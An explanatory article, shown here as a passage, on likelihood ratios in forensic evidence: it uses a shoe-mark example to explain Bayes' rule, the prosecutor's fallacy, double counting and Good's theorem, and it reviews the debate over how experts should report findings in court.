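# Likelihood ratios in expert evidence: the arguments for them and the dispute over reporting them

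## What a likelihood ratio is

A likelihood ratio is the probability of some findings if one account of what happened is true, divided by their probability if a competing account is true. Forensic scientists use it to express how strongly findings such as a DNA profile, a fragment of glass or a shoe mark favour one account over the other. A ratio of 80 means the findings are 80 times as probable under the first account as under the second.

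Most of the interest in this number comes from criminal trials. An expert, such as a footwear examiner, studies the physical material and gives an opinion about it. The fact-finder, the judge or juror who decides what happened, hears that opinion along with the other evidence, such as eyewitness testimony and the alibi. The expert has usually heard little of that other evidence, and the fact-finder could not do the laboratory work.

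Suppose a burglar treads in the flower bed below a window and leaves the mark of a shoe. The police seize a shoe from the defendant's home, and an examiner finds that its sole agrees with the mark in pattern, size and wear. Forensic scientists call the competing statements about what happened propositions, and here there are two:

- H1: the defendant's shoe made the mark.
- H2: another shoe made the mark.

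Even if H1 is true, the examiner might not see this much agreement, because soil crumbles and the defendant may have worn the shoe for another month before the police took it. We might therefore put the probability of the findings under H1 at 0.8. If H2 is true, the agreement is a coincidence, and its probability depends on what share of other shoes would agree with the mark equally well. If one in a hundred would, the probability is 0.01. The likelihood ratio (LR) is then 0.8 divided by 0.01, or 80.

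The 0.8 means little by itself. If half of all shoes would agree with the mark, the LR would be 1.6 and the finding nearly useless; if one in 10,000 would, the LR would be 8,000. Nobody can evaluate the uncertainty of a proposition without considering at least one alternative to it, a principle that the statistics blog StatsChat (2011) takes from the forensic scientist Ian Evett and the geneticist Bruce Weir. Morrison (2022), in *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence*, calls the top of the fraction a measure of similarity (how alike the mark and the shoe are) and the bottom a measure of typicality (how common such a mark is). *Fusing Stylometric and Embedding Systems to Estimate Authorship Likelihood Ratios in Japanese* (2026) applies the same reading to the question of who wrote a text.

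An LR above 1 supports H1 and an LR below 1 supports H2. Findings with an LR of 1 are equally probable under both propositions, so they support neither, however striking they look.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Eighty is not the probability that the defendant's shoe made the mark, and nobody can get that probability from the LR alone. The missing ingredient is how probable H1 was before the examiner's findings came in. Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, shows how the two fit together. Write E for the findings and read the vertical bar as "given". Then

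$$P(H_1 \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)\,P(H_1)}{P(E)}$$

and the same line holds with H2 in place of H1. Divide one line by the other and the awkward term P(E), the overall probability of the findings, cancels:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid E)}{P(H_2 \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H_1)}{P(E \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

The prior odds, on the far right, are the odds of H1 against H2 before anyone takes the findings into account. The posterior odds, on the left, are the odds after the findings are taken into account. Multiplying the prior odds by the LR gives the posterior odds. Every probability here depends on what the person assigning it already knows, and some writers add a symbol for that background information. *Bayesian Hierarchical Random Effects Models in Forensic Science* (2018), a review of statistical methods for evaluating evidence, stresses that the scientist's background information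 differs from the fact-finder's.

Now suppose a juror has heard almost nothing yet and thinks that about a thousand other shoes in the area could equally well have made the mark. This juror's prior odds are 1 to 1,000. Multiplying by 80 gives posterior odds of 80 to 1,000, or 0.08. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so 0.08 / 1.08, or about 7.4 percent. Counting shoes gives the same answer. About ten of the thousand other shoes would agree with the mark by coincidence. The defendant's shoe counts as 0.8 because it had only a 0.8 chance of agreeing, and 0.8 out of 10.8 is again about 7.4 percent.

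Another juror has heard from a neighbour who was fairly sure they saw the defendant climb the fence, and puts the odds at 1 to 1. For this juror, the same findings give posterior odds of 80 to 1, a probability of about 98.8 percent.

| Prior odds of H1 | Posterior odds, LR of 80 | Posterior probability of H1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 80 to 1,000 | 7.4% |
| 1 to 80 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 to 10 | 8 to 1 | 88.9% |
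| 1 to 1 | 80 to 1 | 98.8% |

Both jurors accepted the examiner's findings, used the same LR and did the arithmetic correctly, yet one should still think it unlikely that the defendant's shoe made the mark, and the other should be nearly certain that it did. No LR is therefore big enough to settle a case regardless of what else the fact-finder knows. The legal scholar D. H. Kaye argued in 1979 that a chart like this could help jurors because it shows how a prior would change without asking any juror to provide one. *Bayesian Hierarchical Random Effects Models in Forensic Science* quotes the passage.

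Converting odds into the probabilities in the right-hand column works only if H1 and H2 together cover every possibility. Here they do, as long as a shoe of some kind made the mark. If H2 had been "the defendant's brother's shoe made the mark", the LR would still multiply the odds between the two propositions, but finding the probability of either would also require considering everyone else's shoes.

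### The random-match probability

Experts have often given courts a different number, the random-match probability. This is the probability that an item picked at random from the relevant population would show the same features. The relevant population is the set of people or objects that could be the source if H2 is true. In the shoe example, the random-match probability is 0.01.

The inverse of the random-match probability, here 100, equals the LR, and so gives the strength of the evidence, only when two conditions hold. The findings must be certain if H1 is true, so that the numerator is 1, and the rival source must be like a random pick from the relevant population, so that the denominator is the random-match probability. The shoe mark does not meet the first condition because the findings had a probability of only 0.8 under H1, so its LR is 80 rather than 100.

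A DNA profile from a single person comes much closer. Morrison points out that such profiles are discrete and do not vary within a source, so two good samples from one person should agree. A profile that one person in a million shares then has an LR of about a million, leaving aside relatives and laboratory mistakes. The same speaker never sounds quite the same twice, so in voice comparison the top of the fraction has to allow for that variation.

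The random-match probability is also not the chance that some other shoe made the mark. After hearing the findings, the juror who began at 1 to 1,000 still thinks it 92.6 percent probable that another shoe did. Anyone who reads the 0.01 as a 1 percent chance of another source commits the prosecutor's fallacy. Mortera and Dawid (2008) write in *Probability and evidence* that identification evidence is particularly fertile ground for this fallacy.

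### Weight of evidence

The weight of evidence is the logarithm of the LR. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which is easier. In base ten, an LR of 80 has a weight of about 1.9. The first juror's prior odds of 1 to 1,000 have a logarithm of −3, so the log of the posterior odds is −3 + 1.9 = −1.1, which corresponds to the same odds of 0.08 as before. Unlike the ratio, the scale is also symmetrical around zero. An LR of 80 has a weight of +1.9, an LR of 1/80 has a weight of −1.9, and findings that favour neither side have a weight of zero.

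The statistician I. J. Good, in *Weight of Evidence*, compared weighing evidence to the scales of Themis, the Greek goddess of justice, and gave the example of a fair die and a loaded one that shows a six with probability 1/3. The fair die shows a six with probability 1/6, so a six has an LR of 2 in favour of loading. Any other throw has an LR of 4/5. In tenths of a base-ten logarithm, these LRs are about +3 and −1. The weight of a series of throws is the sum of these values. Four sixes in ten throws give about 12 − 6 = 6, which corresponds to an LR of about 4 and is only weak evidence that the die is loaded.

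Good learned this way of scoring evidence from Alan Turing. At Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, Turing ran the section that attacked the German navy's Enigma cipher machine, and Good joined it in May 1941. *The Secret Life of I. J. Good* (Zabell, 2023) describes how the team used a statistical method called Banburismus to work out which wheel sat in the right-hand position, because the 336 possible wheel orders were too many for their electromechanical equipment to search. Turing called the unit for the scores the ban, after Banbury, the town that supplied the paper for them, and worked in tenths of a ban, or decibans. The weight of evidence from the shoe mark is about 19 decibans. Good thought one deciban, a factor of about 5/4, was roughly the smallest change in the weight of evidence that a person can perceive.

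Turing called the ratio of final to initial odds the "factor" in favour of a hypothesis. Statisticians now call it the Bayes factor, especially when they have averaged over unknown quantities to calculate it, though forensic writers usually say likelihood ratio in that case too. According to Good's *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (1979), Turing did not know that the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had written about the logarithm of this factor in 1878 and called it weight of evidence. Good later judged that Peirce had used only a special case of the idea. The wartime work stayed secret for three decades, and in his 1950 book on weighing evidence, Good credited Turing with the deciban but did not mention Banbury.

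### From the Dreyfus case to the crime laboratory

Scholars had compared probabilities in this way long before Peirce. *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* (2015) traces the practice to Johann Lambert in 1760 and Daniel Bernoulli in 1777. Its first famous appearance in a legal case was in the Dreyfus affair. In 1894 a court-martial convicted Alfred Dreyfus, a French army captain, of passing military secrets to Germany. Alphonse Bertillon, the head of identification at the Paris police, maintained that Dreyfus had written the incriminating letter in his own handwriting, disguised. Bertillon found four coincidences among the 26 beginnings and endings of repeated long words, gave each a probability of 0.2, and multiplied to get 0.0016. France's highest court later asked three mathematicians for a report. Mansuy and Mazliak, in *Introduction au rapport de Poincaré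 pour le procès en cassation de Dreyfus*, say that Henri Poincaré actually wrote it. In *Report of the Experts*, Darboux, Appel and Poincaré (1904) replied that 0.0016 is the probability of four coincidences in four attempts, and gave 0.7 as the probability of four in 26.

Their deeper objection was that a small probability of coincidence does not by itself give the probability of forgery. They imagined two urns, one with 90 white balls and 10 black, the other with the colours reversed. If someone picks an urn at random and draws a white ball, the probability that it came from the mostly white urn is 9/10. But if ten of eleven urns had been mostly white, the probability would be 90/91, by the odds form of Bayes' rule. Since no one could calculate the prior probability of forgery, the experts could say only how many times the coincidences had multiplied its odds. That multiplier is the likelihood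 ratio. Later writers quote the passage as a founding text, which is a little generous, because the same report concluded that it was not legitimate to apply probability to such matters at all. Kaye (2007), in *Revisiting Dreyfus*, went through the record and found that other experts had exposed the errors in Bertillon's arithmetic and that these errors were not why the judges convicted, contrary to the legend that they condemned an innocent man. The court annulled the conviction in 1906.

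Modern forensic use of likelihood ratios dates from the 1970s and 1980s. Lindley (1977), in *Problem in Forensic Science*, considered a burglar who breaks a window, and compared the refractive index of glass at the scene with that of fragments on a suspect's clothing. In the Centre for Statistics' *A Conversation with Colin Aitken*, the Edinburgh statistician credits this paper with showing how to combine similarity and rarity in a single ratio. Ian Evett, then a young document examiner in Britain's Forensic Science Service, brought such problems to Lindley, according to the book *Forensic Interpretation of Glass Evidence*, and the two became the method's best-known advocates. DNA laboratories adopted it widely in the 1990s. It has spread slowly elsewhere. Morrison cites a survey in which 13 percent of laboratories used it for glass, and puts the rate in many other branches near zero.

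### Two claims

People who recommend likelihood ratios usually make two claims together. The first is that the LR is the right measure of the strength of evidence. This is a claim about probability, so if it is true, it applies to a detective or a codebreaker as much as to a court. Morrison reports that the vast majority of experts in forensic inference and statistics support it, and Good offered a theorem that any sensible measure of the value of evidence must depend on the LR alone.

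The other claim is that the expert should work out an LR and report it in testimony, and the fact-finder should multiply it by his or her own prior odds. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) writes Bayes' rule with the prior and posterior odds labelled as the decision-maker's and the LR labelled as the expert's. In the derivation above, every probability belonged to one person. Multiplying one person's odds by another's LR is an additional step, and statisticians dispute whether Bayes' rule justifies it.

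Someone can accept that a likelihood ratio measures the strength of evidence without accepting that experts should report one in testimony. A juror might agree that the strength of the shoe mark as evidence is the ratio of two probabilities, and still ask which shoes the examiner counted to get one in a hundred.

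## Why experts are told to speak about the findings and not the proposition

A court wants to know whether the defendant's shoe made the mark. Most people who recommend likelihood ratios think the footwear examiner should say only how probable the findings are under each proposition, not whether the shoe made the mark or how probable that is.

The argument starts from Bayes' rule, which implies that anyone who gives a probability for H1 after seeing the findings has used prior odds, knowingly or not. Prior odds come from the other evidence in the case, such as a neighbour's report of someone climbing the fence, an alibi, and the number of people who could have stood in the flower bed. Examiners have no special skill in judging that evidence, and the law gives the job to the fact-finder. Examiners should therefore speak about the findings and not about how probable H1 is.

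The step from Bayes' rule is a theorem, so critics have to dispute another part of the argument. The claim that the fact-finder should weigh the other evidence rests partly on competence and partly on authority. Thompson, Vuille and colleagues (2013), in *The role of prior probability in forensic assessments*, point out that courts select jurors for the task, instruct them on the presumption of innocence, and keep certain information from them. If the police have told an examiner about the defendant's earlier burglaries, a probability the examiner gives at trial could reflect them, even though the judge had kept them from the jury.

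Neither reason applies when the expert is the fact-finder. In some places a coroner decides, for legal purposes, whether a death was suicide or homicide, and Thompson and colleagues think a coroner must use prior odds and all the evidence. If the same coroner later testifies at a murder trial, both reasons apply again. In *Case Assessment and Interpretation of Expert Evidence*, a guide for the Royal Statistical Society, Jackson, Aitken and Roberts (2014) make another exception for the early stages of an investigation. A detective with no suspect may want to know which explanation is most probable, and an expert can answer if the priors are explicit and realistic.

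Examiners who speak only about the findings still need some information about the case. The National Commission on Forensic Science, a US advisory body, counted information as relevant to an examiner's task if it changes the probability of the findings under either proposition. It matters that the police seized the shoe six months after the burglary, because six months of wear makes close agreement less probable even if H1 is true. A confession changes neither probability, so the examiner does not need it. *Providing a Forensic Expert Opinion on the “Degree of Force”* (2021) applies the same division between findings and proposition to pathologists and anthropologists, who can compare the two probabilities from experience when they have no numbers.

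An examiner could follow this argument and avoid the proposition by describing only the mark and the shoe. Jackson and colleagues object that bare facts give a court no guidance on how much weight they deserve. This is a reason for the examiner to say something about probability, but it does not settle whether to express that probability as a number.

### "95 percent probable"

Suppose the examiner testifies that there is a 95 percent probability that the defendant's shoe made the mark, which is odds of 19 to 1. The findings have an LR of 80, so the examiner must have started from prior odds of 19 to 80, a probability of about 19 percent before the shoe and the mark were compared. The court never hears that figure, so a juror who thinks prior odds of 1 to 1,000 are fairer cannot know that this is where they disagree with the examiner.

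An opinion expressed in words can also depend on an unstated prior. Jackson and colleagues imagine a handwriting expert who compares a short, undistinctive sample with a suspect's writing and concludes that the suspect "probably" wrote it. The expert may have heard that the circumstantial evidence was strong. If the suspect had instead been one of hundreds of people in a mass screening, the expert might have given a much weaker opinion on the same writing.

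Some experts try to stay neutral by assuming that the propositions start out equally probable. This is common in civil paternity cases, where the analyst multiplies the LR, which paternity laboratories call the paternity index, by prior odds of 1 to 1. An LR of a million then gives a probability of 0.999999 that the man is the father. US courts have generally not allowed this in criminal trials. A 50 percent starting probability of guilt is hard to reconcile with the presumption of innocence, and Thompson and colleagues add that the method gives every man the same starting probability whatever the facts, even an infertile cosmonaut who was in space at the time of conception.

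Equal prior odds are not very neutral. In the shoe case, treating H1 and H2 as equally probable gives the defendant's shoe the same prior probability as a thousand other shoes combined. Treating every shoe alike would give the defendant's shoe prior odds of 1 to 1,000.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

The examiner testifies that if another shoe made the mark, there was a 1 percent probability of agreement this close. The prosecutor then tells the jury that there is only a 1 percent probability that another shoe made the mark, so it is 99 percent certain that the defendant's did. The prosecutor has mistaken the probability of the findings given H2 for the probability of H2 given the findings. This error is called the prosecutor's fallacy, and statisticians also call it transposing the conditional.

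The prosecutor's 99 percent is far higher than the 7.4 percent reached by the juror who started with odds of 1 to 1,000. It would be correct only for someone with prior odds of about 1.24 to 1, who already thought the defendant's shoe had more likely than not made the mark.

A subtler version of this mistake uses the LR itself. "The findings are 80 times more probable if the defendant's shoe made the mark" is correct. "It is 80 times more probable that the defendant's shoe made the mark" states posterior odds of 80 to 1, or a probability of 98.8 percent. It is easy to turn the first statement into the second when paraphrasing, though experiments are needed to show how often jurors do so. Experts can make the same mistake. Jackson and colleagues warn that it may be the source of an expert's posterior probability, and a court that hears only the final figure cannot check.

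### Counting the eyewitness twice

Even an expert who uses a sensible prior and makes no mistakes can mislead a juror. Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 1,000, and the neighbour's account of seeing the defendant climb the fence has an LR of 10. The shoe mark still has an LR of 80. If the neighbour's reliability has nothing to do with how well the shoe fits the mark, the two LRs multiply:

$$\frac{1}{1000} \times 10 \times 80 = 0.8$$

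Odds of 0.8 are a probability of about 44 percent, which is the right answer. Now suppose the examiner has read the neighbour's statement, does this calculation, and testifies that there is a 44 percent probability that the defendant's shoe made the mark. The juror treats this as a scientific result about a shoe. Having also heard the neighbour in court, and found the account convincing, the juror multiplies by 10 again:

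$$0.8 \times 10 = 8$$

That is about 89 percent. The juror has counted the neighbour twice, and nothing in the examiner's testimony would have revealed it.

The examiner could prevent this by disclosing the prior odds of 1 to 100, which already took the neighbour's evidence into account. The juror could then divide the posterior odds of 0.8 by 0.01 to recover the LR of 80, but that is a roundabout way to report it. Adopting the examiner's 44 percent would not solve the problem either, because the examiner may have given the neighbour's evidence much more or less weight than someone who watched the cross-examination would.

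The same difficulty arises whenever people try to pool what they know. *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs* (Salamon and Rayhawk, 2009), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias later reposted on the discussion site LessWrong, gives an example with a coin. Jane and James both think there is a 20 percent chance that the coin is unfair, in which case it lands heads 75 percent of the time. Each flips it five times in private. Jane gets five heads and now thinks there is a 65 percent chance that the coin is unfair. James gets four heads and a tail, and puts the chance at 39 percent.

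Together, Jane and James have seen nine heads and one tail, which makes it 83 percent likely that the coin is unfair. Jane's flips have an LR of about 7.6 and James's about 2.5, so the combined LR is about 19, and prior odds of 1 to 4 become nearly 5 to 1. Averaging their individual probabilities gives only 52 percent. Multiplying their posterior odds gives about 55 percent, because it counts their shared initial doubt about the coin twice. In court, double counting usually exaggerates the case against the defendant, since the evidence an expert has already taken into account tends to be incriminating.

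Likelihood ratios (LRs) cannot always be multiplied together, as commenters on Overcoming Bias soon showed with an example. Jane and James each toss a fair coin, and the proposition is that both coins landed heads. The prior odds are 1 to 3. Each sees heads on their own coin, which has an LR of 3. Multiplying the prior odds by both LRs gives odds of 3 to 1, but if both saw heads, they can be certain that the proposition is true. Multiplication fails here because the observations are not independent if the proposition is false. In that case, one person seeing heads guarantees that the other saw tails.

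Another commenter preferred to give people a posterior probability, because most of them do not know the base rates or how to combine them with a score, and an expert who does can work backwards from the result. This is the best argument for reporting posterior probabilities, and it has some force when the recipient has no other evidence, but a juror always has other evidence.

### "Consistent with" and declared matches

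An examiner can avoid priors by saying that the mark is "consistent with" the defendant's shoe. This is true whenever the findings are possible under H1, and it ignores H2. Jackson and colleagues note that the same mark might also be consistent with a co-accused's shoe, or with 90 percent of the training shoes that young people wear. In the shoe example, the phrase would apply equally to findings with an LR of 1.6 and findings with an LR of 8,000. A listener will probably assume that an expert who mentions consistency has found something significant.

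Declaring a match and then reporting how rare such matches are does bring in H2. The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a US advisory body, proposed this for continuous measurements, with a threshold for how similar two items must be. But a threshold creates a cliff edge. Suppose a laboratory compares the refractive index of a broken window with that of a fragment from a suspect's jumper, and declares a match if they differ by no more than two standard deviations. If the difference is 1.99, the analyst declares a match and reports that only one window in a hundred would match, but if it is 2.01, the analyst declares a non-match and the suspect appears to be cleared.

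If measurement errors follow a normal curve, two pieces of the same window are only about 4 percent less likely to differ by 2.01 standard deviations than by 1.99, yet a cutoff at 2 puts the two results in different categories. A pair that agrees exactly gets the same report as a pair that differs by 1.99, although exact agreement is about seven times as probable for glass from one window. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, credit the name of this cliff-edge effect to Ken Smalldon, whom earlier writers quoted as calling it the "fall-off-the-cliff effect". An LR calculated directly from the measurements falls smoothly as the difference grows. Single-person DNA profiles don't have this problem because they are discrete.

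### Categorical conclusions and the cost of mistakes

Most American pattern examiners report a categorical conclusion, such as "identification", "exclusion" or "inconclusive". An examiner who says "identification" has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

Suppose a false identification is ten times as bad as a missed one. The examiner should then identify the shoe only if the posterior odds are above 10 to 1, which with an LR of 80 requires prior odds above 1 to 8. So the examiner should say "identification" if the right prior odds are 1 to 1 and refuse if they are 1 to 1,000, although the shoe and the mark are the same in both cases. Someone who thought a false identification a hundred times as bad would refuse in both. The examiner therefore needs the prior odds, which belong to the fact-finder, and a judgement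 of how bad each error is, which no laboratory can measure.

Thompson (2023), in *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility*, showed how much the strength of a fingerprint identification as evidence depends on how similar two prints must look before examiners report one. He used results from a large study in which examiners compared pairs of prints whose true sources the researchers knew. In his model, pairs from the same finger usually look more similar than pairs from different fingers, but the two groups overlap, and the examiner says "identification" above some level of similarity. The strength of an identification is the rate at which examiners identify same-finger pairs divided by the rate at which they identify different-finger pairs.

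The examiners in the study set their threshold for an "identification" 2.97 standard deviations above the average for prints from different fingers, which gave an identification an LR of about 500. Lowering the threshold to 2.75 would roughly halve the LR. At 2.0, examiners would identify 88 percent of same-finger pairs and 2.2 percent of different-finger pairs, and the LR would be about 39. The court would hear "identification" in all three cases. In casework the LR might be higher or lower than in the study, since nobody has good data on the thresholds examiners use outside research.

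An examiner who learns that an eyewitness has picked out the suspect may lower the threshold without noticing. This is another way of counting the eyewitness's evidence twice. It can make the examiner right more often while making the court worse at telling guilty people from innocent ones, which Thompson calls the criminalist's paradox. He built a model of a simple legal system in which verdicts depend on one eyewitness and one fingerprint examiner. Lowering the examiner's thresholds by one standard deviation raised the share of guilty suspects convicted from 62.4 to 74.4 percent and the share of innocent suspects convicted from 1.6 to 6.3 percent.

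Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how many of the suspects are guilty. Thompson counted a false conviction as ten times as bad as a false acquittal. The strictest thresholds he tried gave the best results overall if only 10 percent of suspects were guilty, and the loosest did if 90 percent were. Some researchers have therefore argued that examiners can benefit from contextual information about a case. Thompson replies that examiners get this information from police and prosecutors, who may give them an incomplete or slanted account, and that weighing it is not the examiners' job. He also objects to increasing the risk to innocent suspects, even if doing so would convict many more guilty ones. The point about police information seems the strongest objection, because the scheme works only if examiners can tell a strong case from a weak one.

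Reporting an LR removes the threshold, but examiners who know about the eyewitness may still estimate a higher LR than they otherwise would. Thompson recommends keeping such information from them whichever way they report. He also concedes that no one has properly validated examiners' personal estimates of LRs. Categorical conclusions have the same weakness because they also depend on judging how probable the findings are under each proposition.

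### When the examiner judges the alternatives impossible

ISO 21043-4, the part of ISO's international standard *Forensic sciences* (2025) that covers interpretation, requires examiners to assess likelihood ratios (clause 6.2). But clause 6.3 permits a categorical opinion if the examiner judges that the findings could not be obtained under any alternative proposition.

*The Trojan Horse of 'Impossibility'* (Kotsoglou and Biedermann, 2026) sets out a good defence of this clause before attacking it. The defence treats a categorical opinion as an extreme LR expressed in plain words. If the findings are impossible under H2, the denominator of the LR is zero and the LR is infinite. Any prior odds above zero then become infinite posterior odds, so a juror who began at 1 to 1,000 and one who began at 1 to 1 both end up certain. The examiner can speak about the proposition without choosing a prior,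 because the prior no longer makes any difference, and need not weigh the consequences of error, because an error cannot happen.

Exclusions often work like this. If the mark differs in pattern from the defendant's sole, the numerator is zero and so is the LR. Jackson and colleagues accept such exclusions as long as the examiner states the assumptions, for example that nobody has altered the sole since the burglary. Morrison and colleagues add the assumption that the laboratory made no mistake. An examiner can exclude the defendant's shoe by knowing about that shoe alone, but identifying it as the source requires the findings to have zero probability for every other shoe that could have made the mark.

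Kotsoglou and Biedermann's main objection is that examiners cannot justify that zero. Suppose a firearms examiner finds that the marks on a bullet correspond to those on bullets test-fired from a suspect's gun. An examiner who says the correspondence would be impossible with any other gun is making a claim about guns they have never seen. To rule out even one of those guns, the examiner would need to know what marks it leaves and how much they vary from shot to shot. Examiners have often properly studied only the suspect's source. Fingerprint examiners sometimes answer that every finger is unique. Kotsoglou and Biedermann do not dispute this, but a print at a crime scene is usually partial and distorted, and a distorted print of one finger can look like another. Finding no better candidate in a database shows only that the database does not contain one.

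They also ask what "impossible" could mean. It cannot mean logically impossible, since a coincidence never involves a contradiction. If it means physically impossible, no study can establish that for every alternative. If it means extremely improbable, the examiner should report the probability, because a tiny denominator has a very different effect from zero. If one shoe in a million would agree with the mark, the LR is 800,000, which is enough to make most jurors nearly certain. But a juror who starts from odds of 1 to 10 million, perhaps because the defendant was abroad at the time, would still put the probability at 7.4 percent. If the examiner rounded one in a million down to zero without saying so, that juror's initial doubt would have no effect on the result.

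A more charitable reading of clause 6.3 is that it sets the bar so high that no examiner should ever claim to have identified a source. Kotsoglou and Biedermann think this unrealistic, because the examiner's own judgment decides whether the bar has been met. They paraphrase the advice as "It's unscientific to claim 'certainty', unless you feel sure." Under clause 8.4.1, examiners are also not to express categorical opinions as statements of fact, and it is hard to see how an examiner could tell a jury that every alternative is impossible without appearing to state a fact.

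They allow an exception when the possible sources form a closed set. If only five pairs of shoes were in a locked building and the examiner has compared all five with the mark, eliminating four can identify the fifth, assuming no mistakes in the comparison. In chemistry, the standard's requirements do not apply when an analytical method is selective and sensitive enough to identify a substance directly. Jackson and colleagues point out that saying "this is cannabis" still assumes that no unknown substance gives the same test results, though they allow that this assumption may be perfectly sensible.

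Kotsoglou and Biedermann's other objection is that the court should decide whether the defendant's shoe made the mark, and an examiner who declares the alternatives impossible has taken over part of the verdict. This seems weaker than their point about evidence. An examiner who excludes a shoe because its pattern is wrong has also settled the question of source, and so has one who eliminates four pairs out of five, yet few people would accuse either of taking over the court's role. These conclusions are acceptable because the examiner has looked at every item the conclusion is about, which the firearms examiner cannot do.

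## Why the measure has to be a ratio of likelihoods

An examiner who speaks only about the findings has two probabilities to work with. For the shoe mark, they are 0.8 if the defendant's shoe made it and 0.01 if another shoe did. Their ratio is 80 and their difference is 0.79, and the examiner needs a reason to use the ratio rather than the difference. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio, but a juror could do that and still measure the strength of the evidence in another way, such as by how many percentage points it added to the probability of H1. I. J. Good proved that anyone who accepts two premises must base the measure on the likelihood ratio.

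### Good's theorem

Good published several proofs, the simplest in 1989. Let x be the probability of the findings E under H1, and y their probability under H2.

The first premise is that the value of the evidence depends only on x and y, so it can be written as f(x, y) for some function f. In a 1991 passage, Good called this the critical assumption and said it seemed "no more than common sense" (reproduced in Lund and Iyer, 2022, *Bayesian Reasoning and Evidence Communication*).

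The second premise is that an irrelevant finding adds nothing. Suppose that while the examiner compares the shoe with the mark, someone in the next room tosses a fair coin and it lands heads. "The sole agrees with the mark and the coin landed heads" is no stronger or weaker as evidence than the agreement alone. Call the irrelevant finding T and its probability θ. The probability of E and T together is θx under H1 and θy under H2, so the premise requires

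$$f(\theta x, \theta y) = f(x, y) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ above 0 and up to 1.}$$

The difference between the two probabilities fails as a measure. The coin halves them to 0.4 and 0.005, so the difference falls from 0.79 to 0.395, even though the coin has nothing to do with the burglary.

If two pairs of probabilities have the same ratio, the smaller pair is the larger one multiplied by some number between 0 and 1. For example, (0.2, 0.0025) is (0.8, 0.01) multiplied by 0.25. Two heads in two tosses of a fair coin is an irrelevant finding with probability 0.25, and adding it turns the larger pair into the smaller, so f must give both the same value. Since a spinner can supply an irrelevant finding of any probability, the same argument works for any two pairs with equal ratios. The value of the evidence can therefore depend only on x/y, the likelihood ratio (LR).

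The proof excludes θ = 0 because an impossible finding would turn every pair into (0, 0), and all evidence would then have the same value.

Real findings are full of irrelevant detail, like the coin in the example. A cast of the shoe mark records where every crumb of soil lay, and the probability of that exact arrangement is minute whichever shoe made the mark. If the arrangement is equally probable under either proposition, it multiplies x and y by the same tiny number and leaves the ratio unchanged. Good noted that in legal cases the probability of the evidence under either proposition is often below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and thought it must be easier to judge the ratio directly than to judge the two probabilities separately.

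The theorem requires only that the weight of evidence be a function f of x/y, which allows even a constant function that assigns the value 7 to all evidence. An earlier proof of Good's excludes this by requiring that a person's final probability for H1 should depend only on the initial probability and the weight of the evidence. Findings with LRs of 2 and 80 take a juror from the same initial probability to different final probabilities, so they cannot have the same weight. Good added that the weight should increase with the ratio. Many scales meet these conditions, including the LR itself, its logarithm, and (x − y)/(x + y), which runs from −1 to 1 and which the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1952. All these scales rank findings in the same order.

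### What "irrelevant" has to mean

T must be independent of the findings E and the propositions jointly, not just of each separately. Lund and Iyer found a published restatement of the proof that mistakenly requires only separate independence.

Two fair coins illustrate the difference. Let H1 be that the first coin landed heads, H2 that it landed tails, and E that the second coin landed heads. E has a probability of one half under either hypothesis, so its LR is 1. Now let T be the finding that both coins show the same face. T also has a probability of one half, and learning how just one of the coins landed doesn't change that, so its LR is also 1. But E and T together prove H1, because if the second coin landed heads and the coins match, the first must have landed heads too. The probability of E and T together is 1/2 under H1 and zero under H2, whereas the proof assumes it is 1/4 under both.

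Good's own statement of the condition avoids this problem without weakening the argument, because a coin in the next room is jointly independent of everything in the case. The difference between separate and joint independence matters more when an examiner wants to ignore a detail of real evidence because it bears on neither the proposition nor the main finding. The detail may still bear on how the two are connected.

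### Measures that depend on the prior

The second premise alone does not single out the LR. The probability ratio, P(E | H1)/P(E), compares the probability of the findings under H1 with their overall probability. It also satisfies the premise, because the irrelevant coin multiplies the top and the bottom by the same θ. By Bayes' rule it equals P(H1 | E)/P(H1), the factor by which the findings multiply the probability of H1 rather than its odds. The difference measure, P(H1 | E) − P(H1), satisfies the premise too, because hearing about the coin changes neither the juror's prior probability nor the posterior.

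It is the first premise that excludes them. The overall probability of the findings is x times the prior probability of H1 plus y times the prior probability of H2, so anyone who uses it has brought the prior in. The shoe mark shows how much this matters:

| Prior odds of H1 | Difference measure | Probability ratio | LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 0.07 | 74 | 80 |
| 1 to 10 | 0.80 | 9.8 | 80 |
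| 1 to 1 | 0.49 | 2.0 | 80 |
| 10 to 1 | 0.09 | 1.1 | 80 |

The difference measure and the probability ratio both make the strength of the mark depend on the juror's prior, even among jurors who agree about everything to do with the shoes and soil. By the difference measure, the mark is weak evidence for a juror who begins very doubtful, strong for one who begins mildly doubtful, and weak again for one who is nearly convinced. By the probability ratio, it gets steadily weaker as the prior rises.

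Good argued against the difference measure. A rise in probability from 1/2 to 3/4 scores 0.25, and so does a rise from 3/4 to 1, though the first requires an LR of only 3 and the second requires proof. A rise from 0.9 to 1.15 would also score 0.25, but no evidence could produce it. The probability ratio has a similar ceiling. For someone who starts at even odds, the best possible evidence scores 2. The shoe mark scores 1.98 and a DNA profile with an LR of a million scores 1.999998, so the probability ratio is a poor way to tell a court how the two compare.

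The difference measure shows how much the evidence changed the juror's belief, and a lawyer deciding whether a witness was worth calling might well want to know that. But the size of the change depends on the rest of the trial, which the examiner did not hear. This is a good reason to accept Good's first premise in a courtroom, but that reason rests on what the number is for. Anyone who wants to measure the change in belief will reject the premise, and the theorem then gives them no reason to give up the difference measure.

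### The dispute over measures of confirmation

Philosophers of science have argued for decades about the more general question of how much a piece of evidence supports, or confirms, a theory. Milne (1996), in *log[P(h/eb)/P(h/b)] Is the One True Measure of Confirmation*, listed five conditions that a measure of support should meet and derived the logarithm of the probability ratio from them.

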